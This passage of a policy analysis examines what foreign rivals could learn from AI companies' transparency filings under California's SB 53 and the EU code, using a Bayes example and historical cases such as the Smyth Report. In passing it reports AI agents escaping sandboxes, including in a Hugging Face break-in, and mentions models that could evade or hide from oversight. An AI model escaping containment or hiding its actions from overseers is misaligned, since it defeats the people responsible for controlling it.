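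The security questions concerned company practices rather than how to build a model. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission asked whether companies ran models in environments the models could not escape. It also asked how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release. The answers could help an attacker find weaknesses but would reveal little about the next architecture or training run.

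Press accounts do not make clear whether companies had to answer. In Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), the German news agency dpa describes the requests to Chinese companies as binding. But the Commission can make either a simple request or one backed by a formal decision. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic is not public. As of October, the Commission had not found that either company had broken the law.

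The companies replied, and Virkkunen said in November that the AI Office was analyzing their answers. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents they had had, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

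The code's incident rules are much more demanding than SB 53's. A signatory must report within five days if its model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach. The final report must analyze the root cause, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed, whereas SB 53 requires only a short description. Virkkunen's remarks suggest that even these rules had not given Brussels a complete account of what happened at two signatories. Companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so a spy in the AI Office could not learn of those incidents there.

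### An ally with files on American models

The code gives a foreign authority details of American models. The AI Office can legally demand information about them, whereas CAISI, the US government's testing center, relies on agreements with developers. An American official could reasonably ask why the AI Office should have a developer's six-month plans when OES does not. Europe is an ally and not a rival in the sense used here, so the main worries are that a rival could steal from the AI Office what it could not get from the company, and that European governments might use the information to help their own industry.

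The second concern has some basis in EU policy. Virkkunen wants Europe to develop its own foundation models faster so it doesn't depend on American and Chinese ones. But the AI Office is a regulator, and Article 78 protects the trade secrets it receives. An official who passed a Model Report to a European competitor would break the law.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds, and Anthropic cut off access. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports Virkkunen's response that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and would remain a trusted partner. The Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners. This dispute between the US government and Brussels was over access to American models, not the documents that developers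 send to Brussels, so it is only indirect evidence of how the US government would view those documents.

The EU also has a practical reason to protect what it receives. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes how Brussels relies on negotiated access to American models for cybersecurity. A leak of an American developer's plans could make that access harder to get. The code lets companies use a secure channel chosen by the AI Office, and allows redactions from the Model Report where a company's national security laws require them. The outside experts on the Commission's advisory panel have signed confidentiality declarations, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

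These rules cover only authorized readers and do not show whether the AI Office could keep out a hostile intelligence service. The office is also small for the job. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety.

Chinese developers that sell the most capable models in Europe have the same duties under the Act as American ones. The Commission has already asked some of them for information, so the AI Office may obtain details about Chinese models that the US government does not have.

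## What a rival can learn from the published documents

A rival reading American AI companies' documents might look for five things: how capable their best models are, how fast they are progressing, what methods they use, where their security is weak, and what they intend to do. The documents companies must publish under SB 53 touch on all five, mostly in general terms.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic was the first major company to publish its framework, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a framework written for both SB 53 and the EU code. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists these three companies, along with Meta and xAI, among those that published fuller frameworks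 as American and European deadlines approached.

### Capability and pace

A framework describes how capable a model would have to be to worry the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers of cyberattack capability. A model in the highest tier could find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI doesn't list which tier each of its models belongs in, so a foreign reader learns what the company considers dangerous but not how close it is to building such a model.

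Transparency reports are more specific because they summarize test results for a particular model. But a report comes out when customers get the model, and foreign laboratories can often try the model themselves. For example, Anthropic doesn't officially offer Claude in China, yet ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* describes Chinese programmers as fans of Claude's coding tool.

Even an announcement that a model has crossed a danger threshold can mislead, because it may reflect the company's caution as much as the model's ability. OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule that out. Anthropic has acknowledged that ruling out that a model has crossed one of its thresholds is getting harder and takes more subjective judgment than it would like.

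Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for the pace of AI progress. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" when Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. A higher threshold requires a model that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. A rival would want to know whether Google had reached either threshold, but the framework gives no dates for reaching them. If a model reached one and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind would aim to tell the government, but not necessarily the public.

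### Methods

The frameworks cover how companies test models but include very little on how they build them. OpenAI first runs scalable tests that measure stand-ins for dangerous abilities, then has human experts or outside evaluators check the findings. Google DeepMind examines versions of a model after post-training, the stage that refines a model after initial training. It also sets "alert thresholds" that should trigger a warning before the model becomes dangerous.

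A foreign laboratory could adopt these procedures, but it would still have to work out how to train a better model. The two frameworks do not include architectures, training data or scaling laws, all of which could appear in the files that companies send to the EU's AI Office.

### Security

OpenAI's description of how it secures unreleased weights could apply to many careful technology companies. It includes encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person, detailed logs and background screening. OpenAI also writes that it runs models in sandboxes that restrict outbound connections by default. Two months after it published this, its agents escaped from a sandbox in the Hugging Face break-in, using a flaw that a spy could not have found by reading the framework.

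Google DeepMind reveals more, because it recommends a security level from RAND's five-level scale for each threshold. For models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation, it recommends "2+", which is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google DeepMind acknowledges that state actors might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but thinks stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. It recommends level 3 for a model that has accelerated AI research and level 4 for one that can fully automate it.

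A foreign intelligence service could conclude that Google DeepMind's recommended minimum security for a dangerous cyber model isn't designed to keep it out. But the recommendations are for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind says its own security may commonly exceed them, so the service still wouldn't know what defenses it would face. Google DeepMind has also raised the recommendation, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

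Anthropic disclosed a similar limit in May 2025, before SB 53 became law, when it changed which attackers its voluntary policy requires ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of stricter protections, to stop. The policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. An agency that recruits employees would notice the change, though it would probably have tried to recruit them anyway.

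### Intentions

The frameworks are most useful for learning when a company would go ahead with a risky model. Google DeepMind, for instance, may consider that another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. A rival could infer that careless releases by other companies might lead Google to relax its limits.

They also give some idea of how companies plan to use models in-house. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both evidently expect to use powerful ones this way. OpenAI's framework applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model could get around oversight. Google DeepMind reviews "high-risk internal deployments" of models that have reached its thresholds for AI research or for stealth, but its safeguards against misuse by customers apply only to external releases.

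A foreign government might care more about whether American agencies would use a model against it, but the frameworks cover risk management and contain little about that. The Future of Life Institute finds that even on risk, companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and don't make clear who has the authority to decide. A reader often can't predict what a company would do in a close case.

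### How much one clue is worth

Small clues can still add up, and Bayes' rule shows how much each one should change a rational reader's estimate. The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4.

New odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the clue if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

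The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A clue that is equally likely under either hypothesis has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

In a hypothetical case, an analyst for a rival government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an American company has a large hidden lead, meaning an unreleased model far better than anything on sale. The company then amends its framework to require its pre-release safety reviews before extensive internal use as well. The analyst judges that a company with such a lead would make this change 60 percent of the time, and a company without one 30 percent. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds of a hidden lead rise from 1:4 to 2:4, which raises the probability from 20 to 33 percent.

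Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 such companies, 20 have the lead, and 12 of those amend their frameworks. Of the 80 without the lead, 24 also amend theirs. The analyst sees 36 amended frameworks, and only 12 of them, a third, belong to companies with the lead.

So a hidden lead is still less likely than not, even after a clue that points toward one. To reach 90 percent, the analyst would need evidence 36 times as likely with a lead as without one. A second, independent clue that is twice as likely with a lead as without one would raise the estimate to 50 percent. But clues from the same company are rarely independent, and two amendments made for the same reason should count as roughly one clue.

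The absence of an amendment is also a clue, and in this example it would lower the estimate from 20 percent to 12.5 percent. The size of the change depends on the ratio, which the analyst has to guess. With a ratio of 1.2, an amendment would raise the estimate only to 23 percent.

### Shared wording and unusual dates

SB 53 makes the amendment in this example much less informative. Every large developer's framework must now cover extensive internal use, so these companies all publish something on the subject whether or not they have a hidden lead. If a passage appears because the law requires it, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the analyst's estimate stays at about 20 percent.

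Much of the remaining content is standard as well. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies components shared by the policies of twelve companies, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting deployment. METR (2025) also offers a template framework with a section on reporting internal-use risks. A company that fills in a public template reveals very little by using its wording, so a rival would learn mostly from departures such as a new threshold or an unusually specific promise.

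Google DeepMind made a real change like the hypothetical one in September 2025. It began to require a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before large internal rollouts of models that had reached certain thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Google DeepMind had good reasons to make the change even if it was not about to put a powerful model to work in-house, as an analyst might have suspected it was. The EU code had come out that July, and Newsom signed SB 53, which has its own provision on extensive internal use, a week after the change.

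The date of an update can be more informative than its wording, particularly if no update was due. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the dates of the policy's earlier versions. The second came 13 months after the first, and the third more than five months after that. But the fourth, which widened the exclusion for insiders, came only six weeks later, on 14 May 2025.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that the company's most recent model at that point didn't require ASL-3 protections. Anthropic was adjusting the details of a standard it didn't yet need, probably because it expected to need it soon. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that on 22 May the company announced ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4. A careful reader would have had only eight days' warning of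 a public release. The same clue would be more useful if the company were preparing a model that it never planned to announce.

Companies can also update their frameworks off schedule for reasons unrelated to what their models can do. OpenAI lists changes in the law, incidents elsewhere in the industry and new safety standards as possible reasons for a revision, alongside changes in model capabilities. Google DeepMind's April 2026 version came only seven months after its September update and added a lower threshold for models that can hide their actions from basic oversight. That could mean that its models were approaching the threshold, or that its lawyers were preparing for the EU rules. SB 53 requires developers to publish a justification for a material change, which can help a reader choose between such explanations. But developers have 30 days to publish, so the publication date shows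 only roughly when the change was made.

### What would reveal more

A rival would learn much more from a detailed account of internal use. Charnock and colleagues propose that such an account cover what the internal models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it has and how it governs their use. They weigh the value of each kind of information to overseers against the risk of disclosing it.

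| Information about internal models | Value to an overseer | Risk that Charnock and colleagues see |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power spent running them | Suggests how capable they are and how fast the company is automating research | Reveals research strategy; competitors may speed up |
| Relationship to released models | Suggests what safety training they had | Could reveal a new training run long before release |
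| Scores on AI research tests | Show sudden jumps in ability | Mainly the work of running the tests |
| Tasks and independence from human direction | Show how much harm an error could do | Reveals private workflows or new uses; may attract criticism |
| Specific safeguards and attempts to defeat them | Show whether the protections work | Could expose vulnerabilities |
| Training methods that shape behavior | Show how the company tries to make models safe | Little; these methods generally reveal no particular weakness |
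| Rules for staff and handling of incidents | Show whether the company can catch and correct problems | Mostly embarrassment |

They identify computing shares and model families as the two items that could reveal sensitive strategy. A model that belongs to no known family, for instance, suggests that the company trained it from scratch.

Charnock and colleagues worry less about test scores. They recommend two tests, which measure research engineering and programming, and companies already publish results on both when they release a model. But a score for a model that nobody outside the company has seen is some of the most direct evidence of a hidden lead that the company could give, provided the test is still hard enough to separate strong models. Charnock and colleagues note that the best models may be close to the maximum on both tests, which would make the scores less useful to rivals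 and overseers.

They single out four disclosures as valuable and low-risk:

- the worrying behaviors that the company monitors for and its planned responses;
- broadly, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones;
- the safeguards on internal models;
- the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews, and how.

The second item is hard to reconcile with concern about foreign rivals. If the company in the Bayes example announced that its internal model was far ahead of its public one at cyberattacks, and the analyst believed it, the analyst would have little left to estimate. Charnock and colleagues justify this disclosure partly by noting that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies may already require similar information. That shows the extra burden on the company would be small, but a rival could still learn a great deal. Their analysis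 mainly concerns commercial competitors and attackers, and for now they let the companies decide what to publish and what to share privately.

### What companies already volunteer

SB 53 does not require companies to publish any of the figures in the table, and the documents it does require mostly reflect what companies were already doing. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, said that the companies covered were "basically already doing these things". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise finds that the state bills that became law mirror industry practice, while more demanding ones failed. Anthropic gave the same account when it endorsed the bill. It had an interest in presenting the law as easy to follow, but Ji and CSIS agree with it.

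The law has therefore revealed little beyond what companies already publish, though it could reveal more in the future. Anthropic argues that the law keeps companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition intensifies. If a company would otherwise have stopped publishing its safety procedures, the law would be responsible for everything a rival learns from the company's next framework.

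Anthropic's disclosures about its Mythos Preview model show how much a company will volunteer. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it withheld it from the public because of the model's hacking skills, but gave a limited version to a group of companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, for defensive security work. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic described how Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in a widely used video library, and that the model also escaped from a restricted sandbox. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic also published detailed test results and disclosed a 24-hour period of safety testing before wide internal use.

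SB 53 probably required Anthropic to publish some of this. The partner companies were third parties using the model for their own security, which appears to meet the law's definition of deployment, so Anthropic would have had to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. But the law didn't require it to publish the fourfold rise in staff productivity or the model's wide internal use. The productivity figure gives a rival a rough clue about the pace of Anthropic's research, though research also depends on computing power and Anthropic measured its own staff.

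Anthropic's voluntary policy also goes further than California's public disclosure requirements on internal models. Anthropic promises risk reports that cover internal models if they may pose risks beyond those of its public models, though the reports may be redacted. California collects comparable summaries in confidence. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misbehavior, and after the Hugging Face break-in it volunteered that an unreleased model had taken part.

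Companies have commercial reasons to make such statements. A company with a large lead might boast about it, but so might a company that wants customers or investors to think it has one. A boast should therefore only modestly increase a rival's confidence that the lead is real, unless outsiders can check the claim. Partners that test a model on their own software can check at least part of it.

Companies can reveal more by accident than through publicity or disclosures required by law. In late March 2026, Anthropic exposed nearly 2,000 source code files for Claude Code, its programming tool, during a software update. Leaked documents also described a new class of model "larger than Opus", Anthropic's biggest line until then. The source code contained the kind of technical detail that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks do not include.

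### What Chinese readers have noticed

Chinese officials and analysts follow news of the most advanced American models. The clearest official example is an article by Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, in the journal of the country's internet regulator. Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking capabilities (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He warned that such tools threatened China's critical infrastructure but didn't claim that anyone had used either model against China.

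Chen's article shows that China's top intelligence official knew about the capabilities of two American models. Martin doesn't report where Chen got his information, but Anthropic's announcement or ordinary news coverage would have been enough. The next day, the internet regulator released a new version of its AI governance framework that names loss of control as a core risk, but the timing alone doesn't show that American disclosures influenced it.

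Beijing also appears to have considered a response. In August 2026, The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* cited unnamed people who said Chinese officials feared Mythos could become an offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic denied China access. According to the article, the officials were drawing up options, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, but they planned no immediate action.

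Chinese commentary is better evidence of close reading. In articles translated by ChinaTalk, commentators draw conclusions from Mythos's price, its restricted release and its place above Anthropic's older models. One influential technology account, Cyber Zen Heart, inferred that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced far enough to need a new price band. It also observed that Anthropic was withholding its strongest model while "telling you exactly how strong that model is". Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, was more suspicious and suggested that Anthropic could charge companies for protection from the dangers it had announced.

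All of these readers were responding to a product announcement, leaks or news reports. None of the three accounts describes a Chinese official or laboratory using an SB 53 framework or transparency report. Intelligence services don't disclose what they read, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that they ignore the documents.

Founder Park was more worried about losing access to the models themselves. Laboratories that are behind can train their models on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. American officials have accused Chinese companies of doing this. Founder Park warned that if the leaders stopped selling their best models, other laboratories would lose this source of training data and find it harder to learn even how those models solve problems. It also expected AI companies to become more secretive.

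## Past cases in which rivals read official disclosures

Nobody has run a controlled test of what foreign rivals learn from AI transparency laws, and SB 53 is too new to have much of a record. But foreigners have often read documents that a government or company published for readers at home, and those readers or historians have sometimes described what the documents revealed. The cases below are better evidence of what a careful reader can find than of how often rivals look, because people rarely write about documents from which they learned nothing.

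### China's algorithm registry

In the closest case, Western researchers read disclosures made in China. A Chinese regulation that took effect in March 2022 requires companies to register recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose what appears in a social media feed, if the algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the registry. Its purpose is domestic, since the regulation deals mainly with controlling the spread of information.

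The CAC published the first thirty filings in August 2022, from companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) found almost no meaningful detail in them. Most were a single page with six short answers. The social network Weibo, for example, described its "hot search" feature in terms that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed. It said the feature adds up a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an interaction rate.

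Sheehan and Du learned more from the user manual, which the CAC had posted to help companies fill in the forms. Its screenshots showed that companies must name each dataset they used for training, give its source and say whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They must also upload a security self-assessment. The CAC doesn't publish these answers or the self-assessments. The manual also showed that some observers were wrong to believe the registry gave the Chinese government direct access to companies' algorithms or code.

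So foreigners did learn from an AI transparency rule, but they learned more about the regulator than about the technology. Western governments already publish their own equivalent of the manual. The EU code publicly lists what a Model Report must contain, so a foreign intelligence service knows which files in Brussels should describe a developer's plans for the next six months. California has revealed less, because its filing portal gives no instructions beyond the wording of SB 53.

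Sheehan describes in a later study how the rules on recommendation algorithms created the registry and how later rules on synthetic media, such as deepfakes, amended it. In 2023 China extended registration to generative AI in almost the same words as the earlier rules, which made the published rules a poor guide to what officials were doing. Bit Wise explains in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that a second, much stricter system had developed alongside the first. Companies with public-facing chatbots or image generators had to give officials test accounts before launch and might have to retrain a model several times before the officials were satisfied.

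Two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy reached opposite conclusions about this system. One thought companies merely had to register, while the other thought the government was in effect licensing models. To settle the question, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous analyst, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through the process. Even they disagreed on basic points, such as whether the company or the CAC starts the process. A foreign government that relied on the published rules alone could have badly underestimated Chinese officials' control over new models.

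The CAC also publishes lists of the generative AI models that complete the process, which included 190 models by August 2024. It doesn't name the models that are still waiting. Bit Wise cites an estimate from May 2024 that China had 305 models, of which only about 45 percent had registered. Research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to offer them to the public, so a foreign reader couldn't assume that every unregistered model had failed. Similarly, a reader in Beijing who used California's transparency reports to count American models would miss any that their makers used only in-house.

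### The Zhipu and MiniMax prospectuses

Foreign analysts got much better numbers on Chinese AI companies from disclosures required by securities law. In January 2026, the large AI model developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange. To list, they had to publish prospectuses, which give investors the information they need to judge a company.

The prospectuses showed how expensive the race had become for smaller companies. Zhipu had a net loss of 2.4 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025. Caixin Global's *Global Capital, Chinese AI Converge in Hong Kong* (2026) attributes the loss to heavy spending on computing and research. Zhipu spent 1.595 billion yuan on research and development in those six months, including 1.145 billion on computing, according to the newsletter China Innovation Watch. Osawa's *Two IPO-Bound AI Model Developers Reveal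 Their Losses* uses the two filings to show how AI companies struggle without an older, profitable business to pay for their research.

ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* looked at where the two companies got their computing power. MiniMax had no training clusters and rented capacity from cloud providers, most of them Chinese but some based in Singapore. Zhipu had bought some hardware in 2022 and 2023, but by 2025 its five largest suppliers were all cloud companies. All the cloud suppliers it disclosed were Chinese. An American official who enforces chip export controls would find this useful because it shows which suppliers a Chinese laboratory depends on.

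The companies withheld the names of many suppliers and customers, but this didn't always conceal their identities. Zhipu described one major customer as part of a telecommunications company with registered capital of 213.1 billion yuan and listings in Shanghai and Hong Kong. ChinaTalk concluded that the customer was almost certainly the Ningxia branch of China Telecom. A patient reader could try the same method on California's anonymized incident reports.

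The rest of this case has little relevance to SB 53, which doesn't require companies to disclose their spending, suppliers or customers. It may be more relevant to American stock listings. Osawa notes that the two Chinese companies were going public ahead of expected offerings by OpenAI and Anthropic. If American prospectuses are as detailed as Hong Kong's, Chinese readers could learn more about OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing from disclosures required to protect investors than from those required by any of the AI transparency laws.

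A prospectus is also a sales document, so foreign readers have to discount some of it. ChinaTalk found that each company described artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a way that suited its own products. Zhipu told investors that language models would develop through five stages, ending with consciousness, but didn't guarantee that it would reach that last stage.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published an official account of how it had built the atomic bomb. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote the account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, which people soon called the Smyth Report. In the preface, he argued that citizens needed to be informed to decide national policy wisely. He addressed the report to engineers and scientists, who could explain the bomb to everyone else.

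General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, had another reason for publishing the Smyth Report. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel, the report showed journalists and people who had worked on the project what information was still secret. Groves warned in his preface that anyone who disclosed more without permission could face severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

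Groves tried to protect technical details but not the overall picture, such as which methods of producing bomb material had worked, because he thought newspaper readers could work that out anyway. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, some critics at the time thought the overall picture was more dangerous than the details, since it might serve as a roadmap and anyone who followed it would discover the details along the way. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) quotes the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote that the report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel".

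The Soviet Union quickly translated the report. The Soviets also had about 1,000 pages of material from spies, so historians have had to separate what each source contributed. In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, the Princeton historian Michael Gordin argued that the Soviets got most of what they needed from public documents, including how many plants to build, the basic order of the processes and what factory workers had to know.

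The spies' most important contribution was a warning that the simplest bomb design doesn't work with plutonium. That design fires one piece of uranium into another down a tube, like a gun. Plutonium is easier to obtain in quantity than sufficiently pure uranium, but it goes off too early in this design. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, told the Soviets that a plutonium bomb had to squeeze the plutonium inward from all sides instead. The Soviets used this method in their first bomb, which they tested in August 1949.

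The published Smyth Report had practical advantages over stolen papers. Lavrentiy Beria, who directed the Soviet atomic bomb project, suspected that the stolen documents could be a trick and had separate laboratories check them repeatedly. He let only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies see the documents. Many Soviet physicists didn't learn how much their country had stolen until the late 1980s. But the translated report circulated so widely that the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, by his own account, read a copy in a labor camp and later lectured on it to his cellmates.

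Gordin thinks the Soviets would probably have built the bomb without spies, and that it wouldn't have taken them much longer. Nobody can test that judgment, but it suggests that a general description can be very valuable to a rival with enough scientists and factories to act on it. The bombing of Hiroshima had also shown the Soviets that an atomic bomb was possible, which the Americans hadn't known when they started.

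The frameworks that companies publish under SB 53 would be much less useful to a rival as a guide than the Smyth Report, because they contain little about how to build a model. The nearest AI equivalent to the Smyth Report is the confidential Model Report that a developer sends to EU regulators, particularly if it describes a new architecture that worked.

AI also differs from the bomb because a spy can steal a finished model's weights, whereas Fuchs and Hall could only pass on advice about how to make a bomb. Gordin concluded that governments can't stop the spread of nuclear weapons by keeping information secret and should control uranium instead. Advanced chips may be a similar bottleneck for AI, but a rival with stolen weights doesn't need to train the model.

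### What Georgy Flyorov noticed

Secrecy can give information away too. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet nuclear physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across recent foreign scientific journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he saw that they no longer carried articles on nuclear topics and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. That April he wrote to Stalin, having already failed to persuade his colleagues and government officials to resume nuclear research.

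Flyorov was right, but Soviet intelligence had found out before he did. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet agents reported a British and American effort to build a nuclear weapon shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Schweber and colleagues describe how the spy John Cairncross passed on the Maud Report, a secret British study of the bomb, that autumn. A New York Review of Books article on David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb finds it unclear whether Flyorov's letter alone would have made a difference.

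The articles might also have been missing because American physicists had moved to other war work. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most physicists there had done the same. The silence was evidence of a secret bomb project only to the extent that such a project made silence more likely. Flyorov could judge this better than most readers because he worked in the field and knew what the journals used to print.

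An AI company can also give rivals a clue by leaving something out. If it had published detailed hacking results for every new model and then omitted them for the latest one, a rival would wonder why. But if the company kept that model internal, a foreign reader would not expect a report and so would not notice that one was missing.

A sentence in the first edition of the Smyth Report, which ran to about 1,000 copies, mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had almost prevented the plutonium reactors at Hanford from operating. The edition that Princeton University Press published in September 1945 left the sentence out, apparently on purpose. The Soviet translators used the Princeton edition as their main text, but the Russian version includes the sentence word for word.

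The physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948 and concluded that at least one Soviet expert had gone through the report in great detail. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein draws the lesson that trying to hide something can attract attention to it. But the translators may have copied the sentence from the British edition of 1945, where a reader of the blog found it, without noticing that the Americans had removed it. In either case, the deletion failed because other copies were already in circulation. A company that removes a passage from a framework on its website has the same problem if foreign readers saved the old version.

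### Open science and the Soviet Union

By the early 1980s, some American officials feared that open research was helping the Soviet military and wanted tighter controls on scientific communication. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, set up a panel to examine the problem. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), became known as the Corson report after the panel's chairman, Dale Corson.

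The panel received secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI and military intelligence. It found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology with military uses, but that "very little" of it came from universities and open scientific communication. None of the well-documented cases of significant loss involved open scientific communication.

The Soviets also used published material. US intelligence officials estimated that Soviet and East European intelligence services had been involved in acquiring about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology, using both open and secret methods. Most of the rest came through other Soviet organizations, which made legal purchases and collected publications. A very small percentage of the technology came from direct exchanges with scientists and students.

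In *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*, Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982) estimated that perhaps 100,000 people in the Soviet Union were sifting unclassified technical documents from the West and Japan and distributing them. They doubted that this was an effective way to get technology into use. But they also said the Soviets first took whatever they could from open sources, then used illegal purchases or espionage to get the rest. A published document that contains no secrets can therefore still help a spy by narrowing down what is left to steal.

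The evidence that open papers had harmed American security was also thin. To show such harm, an analyst would have to trace information from its American source to the Soviet Union, then into Soviet technology and finally into a better weapon. The National Academies panel had plenty of evidence that the Soviets tried to collect information, but only fragmentary evidence of how it helped their military. The government group responsible for studying the problem had started work only in late 1981. Anyone who tried to measure what a Chinese laboratory gained from an SB 53 framework would have the same difficulty tracing the information.

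The intelligence agencies worried most about know-how, the practical skill that researchers pick up by working alongside others and rarely write down. The panel distinguished this from scientific theory, knowledge of how a field is progressing, and information built into equipment. The public documents under SB 53 mostly give a rough idea of progress. By the agencies' reasoning, a rival would gain more from hiring an experienced engineer away from OpenAI than from reading its framework.

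The panel's case for openness rested on the costs of secrecy. Controls would slow American research, make it harder to train new scientists and raise costs for technology companies. They wouldn't protect information for long either, because the Soviets had so many other ways to get it. American scientists also learned about Soviet research through open contacts. The panel therefore preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy", which meant staying ahead by doing better research. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless a technology met all of these conditions:

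- it was developing rapidly and could soon move from basic science to practical use;
- it had direct military applications, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques;
- the Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

AI clearly meets the first condition, but a published safety framework would probably fail the third. A foreign military would probably gain little in the near term from knowing which tests OpenAI runs before a release. A new training method would come much closer to meeting all four conditions, if no laboratory in a rival country had already discovered it.

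The argument for openness applies only partly to safety frameworks, though. Openness was supposed to keep the United States ahead by letting American scientists build on each other's published results. Safety frameworks may help other companies improve their own precautions, but they do little to advance the technology. Chinese AI companies may also be quicker to use what they read than Soviet military designers were. The panel found signs that the Soviet designers had weak incentives to innovate, whereas Zhipu and MiniMax train their own large models and have to compete for customers.

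### Unequal disclosure

The American Security Project's *The AI Threat Transparency Gap* compared thirty AI companies in the United States and China. It found that 60 percent of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks involving their products, services or customers.

This supports the complaint that Chinese readers can learn things about American companies that Americans can't learn about Chinese ones. But the comparison covers voluntary reports, so transparency laws may not have caused the difference. It also doesn't measure how useful the reports are to rivals, and a detailed report on how criminals misused a chatbot may be of little use to a foreign laboratory. The Hong Kong prospectuses gave American readers more information about computing suppliers than Chinese readers get from SB 53.

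Chinese officials may know much more about their own companies' risks than the public record shows, since they test public-facing models before launch. American readers see only the names of the models that passed. Zhipu may be the most likely to publish more, since it was the only Chinese company to sign international AI safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, according to ChinaTalk.

Deutch and colleagues saw a similar imbalance in 1982, when more scientific information flowed to the Soviet Union than came back. They considered this normal because the United States was ahead in most of the relevant fields and had more to share. Such a lead explains less of the difference in AI risk reporting, because a company doesn't need to be ahead to describe how people misuse its products.

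## Telling regulators and auditors instead of the public

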